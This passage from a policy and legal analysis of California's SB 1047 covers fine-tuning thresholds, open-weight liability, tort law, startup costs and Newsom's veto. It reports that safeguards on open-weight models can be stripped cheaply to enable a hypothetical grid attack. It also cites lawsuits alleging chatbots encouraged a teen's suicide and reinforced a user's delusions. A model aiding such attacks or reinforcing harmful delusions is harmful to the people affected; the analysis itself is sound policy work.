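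The Assembly committee's staff doubted that the June threshold was set at the right level. The threshold left the original developer responsible for changes that used up to nearly a third of the computing needed for a covered model, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" developers could guarantee safety over that range. They compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, adding about one part in 65 million to a model's training data can start to change its behaviour. The leaked figure may be wrong, and a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, but the gap is too wide for either point to weaken the comparison much.

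The dollar condition mainly protected smaller companies. Calvin stressed that no agency could change it. He added that only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward the required amount, so it would not inherit duties from unknown work others had done before it downloaded the model. He expected courts to stop companies from deliberately splitting one large job between them.

Supporters often said that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner once it had spent $10 million. Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, made this claim in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Democrats in Congress. The claim left out the required number of operations, which was harder to reach at 2024 prices. The table shows how the bill would have applied to a company that spent $12 million.

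| Market price of 10^18 operations | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Operations that $12 million would buy | Status of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $30 million | 1.2×10^25 | Derivative of the original |
| $0.70 | $21 million | 1.7×10^25 | Derivative of the original |
| $0.35 | $10.5 million | 3.4×10^25 | New covered model |

A $12 million project would have made the company a developer only once the price fell below 40 cents. Until then, the original developer would have remained responsible for the altered model, and the company that altered it would have had no duties under the bill.

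Encode Justice also wrote that responsibility would rest on the fine-tuner "and not on the original developer". The enrolled text did not go that far, because it required the original developer's protocol to address the possibility that somebody would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. If the original developer had ignored that possibility and its model supplied most of the dangerous ability, the Attorney General could have sued both it and the fine-tuner. Anthropic had noted in its July letter that several companies might share the fault.

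Even in the July text, modifying a covered model made someone a developer only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations. Critics overstated the bill's reach. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on August 2 that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm was right that fine-tuning had no dollar threshold at the time.

### A $600 million attack with a downloaded model

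Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a covered model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. An attacker downloads a copy and removes its safeguards. According to Brookings, people could do this to the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The altered model gives the attacker exact instructions for damaging California's power grid, and the attack causes $600 million in losses.

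The losses are large enough for a critical harm, and the network is critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would have depended on further facts.

The exclusion for public information would have protected the developer if the attacker could have found the same instructions on ordinary public websites. It probably would not have if the instructions were scattered across specialist manuals. Calvin wrote that the August wording was meant to cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a weapon, and the same reasoning would apply to manuals for electrical equipment. However, a court might have given little weight to a sponsor's summary.

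The alternative source might also have been another AI model. The exclusion for public information covered sources "other than a covered model", so a smaller model below the bill's thresholds could have helped the developer's case, but a rival's covered model could not. The developer might still have argued that its own model made no material difference because the attacker would have used the rival's. That argument could have let two careless developers each escape liability by pointing to the other. The wording of the exclusion suggests that the Legislature didn't want the availability of one covered model to excuse the developer of another, although the text did not state this directly.

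Suppose the attacker used a version that a second company had fine-tuned for $12 million to work with industrial equipment. If computing cost $1 per 10^18 operations, this version would have been a derivative, and only the original developer would have had duties under the bill, although the second company could still have faced a negligence claim. At 35 cents, the second company would have been a developer too, and would have had to test its version and write its own protocol. If its fine-tuning had taught the model about electricity networks, the original developer could have argued that its contribution was minor. That argument would have failed if the original model could already plan the attack.

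The developer's testing would have mattered most. The protocol had to explain how the tests accounted for the removal of safeguards, so a developer that had tested its model only with the safeguards in place would have been in breach, no matter how well the model refused dangerous requests.

A developer that had tested copies without safeguards would have been in a much stronger position. If capable testers had found that such copies gave attackers little help, a court might well have decided that the developer took reasonable care, even though the tests turned out to be wrong. If the testers had found that the copies could plan the attack and the developer had published the weights anyway, the developer would probably have broken both the duty of care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

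Safeguards that anyone can remove for $2.50 offer little protection, so the decision to publish a model's weights would have depended largely on what the model could do without safeguards. A company that kept its weights private could have relied on monitoring, account bans and later fixes. The enrolled text did not exempt open-weight models from these duties, and their developers would have found the same standard of care harder to meet.

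### The open-source objection

The objection has three premises. A developer cannot control or recall a model after publishing its weights. It also cannot foresee or prevent everything people will do with the model. If the law makes the developer liable for those uses, companies will stop publishing weights, and researchers and small businesses will lose models they could not afford to build.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the case most prominently. In an August 6 commentary in Fortune, Li (2024) wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse along with the person responsible. She thought developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use of their models. She also argued that a required "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models, because somebody might delete those models.

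Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She believed small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger ones gave them away. She cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

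The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also warned that liability for downstream uses would make open sourcing "unviable". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Both statements concern earlier versions of the bill. Mozilla (2024) was more moderate in an August 8 letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which develop or host open models. The three organisations supported the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

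Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024). Meta had an interest in the outcome because it was the best-known American company publishing the weights of large models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued in 2024 that legislators should regulate deploying models in working systems rather than releasing weights, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

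### Control over published weights

The final bill did not require developers to recall published weights, which opponents rightly said nobody could do. Its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer.

The wording was less clear when Li and Lofgren wrote. The July text limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. But it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener wrote to Lofgren on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the bill clearly did not require a developer to shut down a model that had left its possession. That was the more sensible reading, but Brookings more fairly called the provision ambiguous. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding the missing limit.

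Some critics kept raising the objection. While the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, law professor Mark Lemley said in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers could not track changes to their models or make sure that an "off switch" would work. The point about the off switch no longer applied, but the one about tracking did, because developers still had to anticipate changes they could not see.

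Lofgren had also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". That danger is greater with a closed model, which customers reach through the developer's own computers. A business with its own copy of the weights does not depend on the developer for access. One shutdown duty might still have affected such a business, because operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources of a customer using enough computing to train a covered model.

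The objection's first premise, that published weights are hard to recall, defeats a duty to shut models down but strengthens the case for a duty to test them before release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user, but if the weights are public, people can keep using the flawed copy.

### Foreseeing and preventing misuse

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI companies, compared models to electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a manufacturer liable for every harmful use would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Ng concluded that legislators should regulate applications, such as medical devices, instead of the underlying technology.

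He repeated the argument in an essay for TIME after the Assembly passed the final bill. He gave the amendments some credit for removing the perjury provision and adding dollar thresholds, but still objected that a provider cannot "guarantee" that nobody will misuse its technology.

In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a reply to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that developers only had to adopt reasonable safeguards against a short list of catastrophes, not predict every use of their models. The bill did not require them to guarantee that their models would cause no harm.

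The bill also did not cover Li's "budding coders" unless they spent $100 million on computing to train a new model or met the fine-tuning threshold. Li accepted that academic models fell below the limits at the time, but she worried that they might exceed them if public funding for AI research grew.

In its July letter, Anthropic answered the comparison with ordinary tools by arguing that AI models are different, because developers can in principle train them to refuse to take part in destructive acts. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, courts "would (rightly) not hold the laptop manufacturer responsible", because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

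This is a good answer for a closed model but a weaker one for an open-weight model. Training a model to refuse achieves little if an attacker can undo the training for $2.50. Anthropic did not address this in the letter. Because it sold access to closed models, it would have found the duty it described easier to meet than Meta would.

Apart from refusals, laptops and AI models also differ in the expertise they can give an attacker. A laptop gives every user much the same general help, so a terrorist has to bring the expertise, but a capable model might supply it. The model's developer can test for this before publication and withhold the model if the results are bad. Ng's comparison to a motor is fair for a model that adds little to what an attacker already knows, but not for one that can turn an amateur into a competent attacker.

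Regulating applications would not have replaced the bill either. Rules for medical devices make hospitals safer, but they don't stop someone planning a mass killing, who won't apply for approval. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, that it regulated "model development instead of misuse". The August text did keep this approach. The signatories and the bill's sponsors disagreed about whether punishing misuse is enough when one attack could kill thousands.

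### Whether companies would have stopped publishing weights

The amendments weakened the third premise least. In a letter of August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and warned of "very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They had not yet studied the amended text. On August 19, after seeing the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, told the Assembly Speaker that the bill had improved but would still push developers of highly capable systems towards closed models (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

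Brookings, which defended the bill against many criticisms, partly agreed with the open-source objection. It wrote that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless, but said this mattered only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already impose a similar standard.

Suppose publishing a model's weights carries a 1% chance of the $600 million attack, and the developer expects a court to hold it liable for the full amount. Its expected loss is $6 million, so it will keep the weights private if publishing them would bring it only $5 million in goodwill and free improvements. But publication might also be worth $50 million to universities and startups that pay nothing for the model. Liability would then deter a release whose total benefits exceed its expected harm.

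Without liability, by contrast, the company would publish for its $5 million benefit even if the chance of the attack were 20% and the expected damage $120 million. A court applying a standard of reasonable care can avoid both mistakes if it counts the benefits to outsiders as well as the risk to them. The bill did not specify whether courts should count those benefits, so a cautious company would have had to decide whether to publish without knowing if they would.

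The deterrent would have applied only to a narrow group of models, those expensive enough for the bill to cover and capable of materially enabling a catastrophe once their safeguards were removed. The developer of an open-weight model that testers found harmless without safeguards would have paid for compliance but faced little risk of liability. The sponsors could fairly say that the bill discouraged dangerous releases rather than open ones, though opponents could reply that nobody had a reliable test for which open releases were dangerous.

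Lofgren and Eshoo also objected that if California restricted publication, somebody could publish the same kind of model elsewhere and Californians could download it. Wiener had told Lofgren that the duties would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it developed its models. That is a reasonable answer for large American companies, which would be unlikely to leave the state, but it does not address a foreign developer that does no business there and posts its weights online.

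### How close open-weight models came to the frontier

That problem has become more important since the veto. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The closed model's lead shrank from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. Both figures measure general ability, so they do not show how much the models would help an attacker.

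Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 came from Chinese companies, and some were cheap to train. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. The run took roughly 3×10^24 operations, judging by the model's published size and training data. That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had been based in California.

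A model like V3 would also have complicated cases against American developers. Because it was not a covered model, it could have counted as another public source of the same information. If an ordinary person could have obtained the attack instructions from V3, the developer of a covered model could have relied on the exclusion. The exclusion would therefore have applied to more cases as cheap open-weight models improved, unless the Legislature lowered the thresholds.

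The short lag between closed and open models supports both sides of the dispute. Because of it, researchers and small companies had more to lose if American developers stopped publishing weights, and California could have prevented less harm by making them stop. But a dangerous ability in a closed model may also soon appear in a downloadable model that nobody can recall, which leaves little time to learn how to test for it.

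## Whether the bill created new liability: industry's case and the replies

Opponents of SB 1047 usually assumed that it would make AI developers liable for harm they could otherwise have ignored. Wiener and the sponsors said developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, which includes negligence, and that the bill only spelled out what that care meant for the largest models.

Both sides set out their reasoning in letters during the summer of 2024. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organised an open letter against the bill. Over 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz together on July 1, and Andreessen Horowitz replied on August 2. These letters all predate the August amendments, which removed some of the disputed provisions.

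### The two arguments

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) argued from three premises:

1. In California and most other states, people can already sue a developer in tort if its model causes or contributes to harm.
2. This existing liability applies to every model, large or small, and any injured party can rely on it.
3. Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue, only over models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only if the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed.

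He concluded that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what developers already faced, and that startups faced no new liability.

The third premise was wrong about the bill at that time, because the April and July texts both let the state seek civil penalties from a developer that had harmed nobody. The conclusion also compared the wrong things. SB 1047 would have kept existing claims and added the state's, so even a narrow new liability would have increased a developer's total exposure.

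Other supporters described the change more carefully. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill "clarifies existing tort law" and ties a company's liability to the quality of its safety and security protocol. Mowshowitz wrote that a careless developer whose model caused a catastrophe would probably lose in court with or without the bill. He thought SB 1047's main effects after a disaster would be to give the court the protocol and risk assessment as evidence and to give the Attorney General clear standing to sue.

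Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill did create new civil liability:

1. Developers' existing liability is limited, because a contract between developer and user usually covers the use of software, and this can bar negligence claims for purely financial loss.
2. The bill would add complex duties, including cybersecurity measures, a written protocol, annual reviews and outside audits.
3. The Attorney General could enforce those duties with penalties based on training cost and with orders to shut down or delete a model.

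The firm concluded that these remedies went "well beyond existing tort law".

These arguments are largely compatible. Wiener was mainly describing what victims could do after a disaster, and Andreessen Horowitz mainly what the state could require and punish. But they disagreed about how much a victim could recover without the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill unnecessary because federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said that the law already forbade many of the worst uses of AI. Those laws punish the attacker but do not require a developer to find out whether its model would help with an attack.

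### What victims could already recover

In the earlier example, an attacker used a downloaded model to damage California's power grid and caused $600 million in losses. Of that, $100 million might be damaged equipment and $500 million sales that shops and factories lost during the outage. Without SB 1047, the victims' claims would have depended on several unsettled questions.

The developer would probably have denied owing any duty to people it had never dealt with. In California, everyone owes others ordinary care by default, and the state's Supreme Court said in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) that courts should make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy. But the court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that people who did not create a danger generally need not protect others from a third person's wrongdoing, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or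 the wrongdoer.

The victims would therefore have argued that the developer helped to create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to listeners who tracked down a disc jockey as he drove around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver, and the court held the station liable. A developer that publishes a model capable of planning an attack has also added to a danger. But the station's contest encouraged people to drive fast, whereas developers normally forbid attacks in their terms of use.

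Foreseeable harm does not always create a duty either. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the court decided that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from infecting their families with COVID-19, because the burden on employers and the community would have been too great. A developer could have made a similar argument about the burden of being liable for every crime committed with its model.

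The attacker's crime would also have given the developer a defence on causation. Under California's standard jury instructions, someone else's crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability if the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone was likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of crime. A developer whose own tests had shown that the model could plan attacks on a power grid would have had difficulty using this defence. SB 1047 would not have changed the rule, but the assessments it required would have given victims better evidence of what the developer had foreseen.

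Existing law helped least with purely financial losses. Andreessen Horowitz cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which a homeowner could not sue his bank for negligence over how it handled his request to modify his loans. The parties in that case had a contract, whereas the shops and factories had none with the developer.

*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) would have supported the firm better. A gas leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Under the same rule, the developer might have had to pay for the $100 million of damaged equipment but none of the $500 million in lost sales.

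Wiener was therefore right that victims could already sue, but he made their position sound stronger than it was. Legal scholars also disagreed about how far existing law would reach. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers who neglected leading safety practices could face substantial liability under existing law. They were less certain about misuse by third parties, which they expected states to treat differently.

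Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) supports Andreessen Horowitz's account of the past, because it describes decades in which software makers largely escaped tort liability. Choi expected this to change as software increasingly controlled physical objects. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil was more pessimistic about negligence, partly because victims might be unable to identify a specific precaution a developer should have taken.

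Recent lawsuits have begun to test existing law, mostly over harm to individual users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including negligence and product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 on a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the plaintiff had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. The case closest to the SB 1047 dispute is the one the estate of Suzanne Adams brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Her son had killed her, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT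 reinforced his delusions about her. That raises the question of whether a developer owes a duty to someone a user kills. None of these cases concerns an attack on the scale that SB 1047 addressed.

### What was new on any reading

| | Ordinary negligence | SB 1047, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The injured person | The Attorney General |
| Earliest point for a claim | After an injury, for damages | After a breach, for an injunction |
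| What the developer must do | Whatever reasonable care requires | Also publish a protocol, hire auditors, file compliance statements and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Payment | Compensation, and punitive damages in extreme cases | Also a penalty of up to 10% of training cost, or 30% for later violations |
| Contract terms that waive liability | Courts sometimes enforce them | Void for liability under the bill |

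Andreessen Horowitz was right about these additions. Negligence law might lead a sensible company to write a safety plan, but it does not require the company to publish the plan or have an outsider check it every year. A developer could have taken reasonable care with its model and still broken SB 1047 by reporting a theft four days late.

Even without SB 1047, California's public lawyers can sue over a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld much of an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. The Attorney General might have tried to use a similar theory to sue over a dangerous AI model. SB 1047 would have replaced that uncertain claim with an express power to sue.

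The two sides also argued in their letters over criminal liability. Under the bill's July text, a senior officer had to certify the developer's risk assessment under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed in an open letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Wiener called this false because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just an honest mistake or a bad prediction.

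Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument. It accepted that Wiener was generally right about purposeful conduct, but said officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size of risks. It predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, making the certificates less informative. This was a reasonable concern about incentives, but it did not support Y Combinator's claim about jail. The August amendments removed the reference to perjury but kept the signed statement.

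### How the bill could have helped private plaintiffs

The bill gave victims no express right to sue, but a breach of it could have helped them in an ordinary negligence case. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves four things:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or an injury to a person or property.
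3. The event was of the kind that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group of people whom the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Suppose the attack on the power grid burned an electrical engineer, who then discovered that the developer had never assessed whether its model could help with such an attack. Section 22603(b) required that assessment before release. The engineer would still have had to prove that an assessment would have led the developer to prevent the attack. If he proved this, the court would probably have presumed carelessness, because SB 1047 aimed to protect the public from this kind of event. The developer would then have had to justify skipping the assessment.

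The presumption would have been much less useful for the bill's general duties of reasonable care. To show that the developer broke one of them, the engineer would have had to prove that it was careless, which the presumption was supposed to save him from proving. The presumption would not have helped the shops and factories, because section 669 requires an injury to a person or property. California appeals courts have generally held that the section cannot create a duty of care where none exists, so the engineer would still have had to persuade the court that the developer owed him one, although he could have cited SB 1047 as evidence of public policy.

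The enrolled bill preserved these possibilities, because Section 22608 left existing claims intact and, under Section 22606(e), the enforcement provisions did not limit other laws. A developer could not have argued that complying with SB 1047 was all it owed victims.

The Legislature could have restricted private suits more clearly. *Financial Code section 3415*, part of California's law on digital financial assets, states that its chapter does not give residents a private right of action. The state's consumer privacy law goes further and states that nothing in it can serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 1047 contained neither restriction. The section number 22606, which SB 1047 used, now belongs to an unrelated provision of a law on companion chatbots, *California § 22606* (2025).

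California's Unfair Competition Law might have offered another way to sue. It allows people who have lost money or property to challenge an unlawful business practice, even if the law the practice violates gives them no right to sue. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). A business that had paid for access to an unlawfully released model might have sought an injunction or its money back, but it could not have obtained damages. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also use the Unfair Competition Law to seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

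Andreessen Horowitz's letter did not mention section 669 or the Unfair Competition Law. Together they would have supported its case better than the argument about contracts did, because under them new statutory duties can increase private liability without a new private right to sue. Wiener's statement that only the Attorney General could sue was accurate about suits directly under the bill, but other plaintiffs might have used a breach of the bill in suits under these other laws.

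### The burden on startups

The large companies and their trade associations also made practical objections. Google and Meta raised concerns about the bill with legislators, and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Google helps fund, campaigned against it. In the spring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". A coalition of trade associations called the bill a catch-22, because developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until afterward.

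The committee's staff answered that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make such a determination. A developer that could not could still train the model under additional safeguards. The staff also noted that Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release. That promise is a good reply to the claim that testing was impossible, but a voluntary promise carries much less legal risk than a duty the state can enforce.

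Startups featured more often in the public campaign. Y Combinator warned in a letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), that compliance and the fees to fund the Frontier Model Division would take up many AI companies' time and money. The August amendments removed the Division and its fees. Wiener's main reply was that startups had no duties unless they trained a model costing more than $100 million or did very extensive fine-tuning.

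Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and said that the training costs of early-stage AI startups routinely exceeded it. As evidence, it said that many such companies, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to the money a company raised. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $40 million on each of two models would not have trained a covered model.

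The firm also pointed to three existing models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, whose training had used more than 3×10^25 operations. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. The firm misapplied the threshold, which was for the computing a company added when fine-tuning a covered model, not the total used to train a model from scratch. All three models also came from very large or very well-funded companies.

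The bill could still have affected a startup below the threshold through its suppliers. Andreessen Horowitz noted that businesses relying on a covered model might suddenly lose it if a court ordered the developer to shut it down. Developers might also have raised their prices to pay for compliance. The threshold does not address either concern, although shutdowns and higher prices would have affected large customers as well as small ones.

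Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo also warned that the bill could entrench the largest AI companies. If lawyers, tests and auditors cost every covered developer $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the training cost for a company with a single $100 million model, but only 0.5% for one with a $1 billion model. The relative burden would have been heaviest for the smallest covered developer. But a company below the threshold would have paid none of it, which would have given it a small advantage over its largest rivals.

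*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill would deter small businesses from using open models. It noted that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits. But the bill gave these users no duties unless they also became developers or operated large computing clusters.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed estimate of what compliance would have cost. Anthropic's August letter is the best evidence from a company that expected the bill to cover it. Anthropic thought the amended bill was probably a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and would largely exempt smaller ones. Its view deserves some weight because it would have had to pay these costs and had criticised the earlier version. But it already had a safety policy and billions of dollars in investment, so its view is weaker evidence of how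 the bill would have affected a new developer just above the threshold.

Some young companies later trained models of that size. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3. xAI released the model in February 2025, less than two years after the company's public launch, and had raised about $12 billion by then. The bill could therefore have covered a new company, but it was unlikely to cover one that could not afford lawyers.

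### Leaving California

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception* that the letter made few arguments against the bill and instead cited other opponents.

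Y Combinator argued that California had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes, so the departure of even a few successful startups might hurt the state's finances. Andreessen Horowitz added that California ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that Tesla and part of the old Hewlett-Packard had moved their headquarters to Texas.

Those figures and examples concern technology companies in general, but AI was much more concentrated in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Bay Area companies had received more than $27 billion in the previous year, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. This shows that AI companies had strong reasons to be there, but not how many would have stayed under SB 1047.

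Wiener said the warning that companies would flee California was a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. He said people had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and been wrong. More importantly, he argued that the bill would still apply to a company that left California but did business there, a point he later repeated to Lofgren.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, and its objection was stronger than Wiener acknowledged. The bill never stated that it covered only developers who did business in California. Courts normally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct outside the state, so the firm argued that a developer could avoid the bill by moving. A company that trained its models in Nevada might well have argued that California could not dictate what it did before training began.

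The argument is much weaker for models that the company offered to Californians. Releasing a model to customers in California is conduct in the state, and the ban on unreasonable risk applied to releases. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, even though farmers raised most of them in other states. Andreessen Horowitz cited the case because a majority of the justices still accepted that a state law can be invalid if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. But California won, and a court could have treated AI models similarly. Moving also would not have prevented negligence suits by victims in California.

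A developer might have withheld its models from the state instead of moving. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had announced in 2024 they would hold back some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, but Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released that April, still excluded companies based there. Withholding a model from California would have been harder for companies whose engineers worked in the state.

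The prediction that SB 1047 would make companies leave California was never tested, because the bill was vetoed. The continued growth of AI companies in the state since 2024 therefore does not disprove it.

### A matter for Congress

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models, because different state rules would be confusing. The US Chamber of Commerce also called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. A single national standard would benefit companies that release the same model everywhere, and catastrophic risks such as biological weapons concern the whole country.

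Wiener accepted that Congress had an important role but doubted that it would act. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". In August, Anthropic likewise feared that Congress would not act in time, though it thought the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle national security risks.

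Events since then have mostly supported them. The main federal effort in 2024, an executive order by President Biden, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two years after the veto of SB 1047, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to guard against catastrophic harm.

OpenAI continued to ask for national rules. But in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) also said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and acknowledged that the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. It now urged the state not to duplicate them. The letter weakens any claim that such requirements were too burdensome for OpenAI, though it is consistent with the company's objection to having several sets of rules.

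Congress has also declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

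## The governor's veto message

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only law on catastrophic AI risk "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he objected to how SB 1047 selected models for regulation and to what he considered a lack of evidence behind the bill.

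### The stated reasons

The message is short and runs its arguments together, but it rests on five premises:

1. SB 1047 selected models by the cost and amount of computing needed to develop them.
2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.
3. A law that covered only large models could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".
4. The bill applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, and took no account of whether people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
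5. Rules for AI should follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what the systems can do, and should keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 did not meet this standard.

Newsom concluded that the bill was not the best way to protect the public and suggested that it might curtail innovation. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California but did not explain how the bill would have affected them.

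None of these premises concerns liability. Newsom did not discuss reasonable care, the Attorney General's power to sue, the penalties tied to training cost, or a developer's responsibility for what others do with its model. In a letter of September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies had asked him to veto the bill partly because of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". Newsom did not repeat this claim, which described the bill poorly because the bill relied largely on reasonable care.

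Newsom came closest to discussing liability when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not say whether he meant only criminals who misuse a model, for whom the law already provided severe consequences, or also developers who neglect safety. SB 1047 would have created consequences for those developers that the Attorney General could enforce, though several of its terms were far from clear. Newsom also did not say whether he thought the bill's penalties were too high, too low or too vague.

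The veto message gives no grounds for treating the veto as a decision against liability for AI developers, although news reports of the veto often presented the bill as a liability law. Gluck (2024), for example, wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the bill would "impose a form of liability" on developers. The veto also did not change existing negligence law. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, took some comfort in this, saying in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that the debate had made developers more aware that they already had to take reasonable care.

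### Small models and the size threshold

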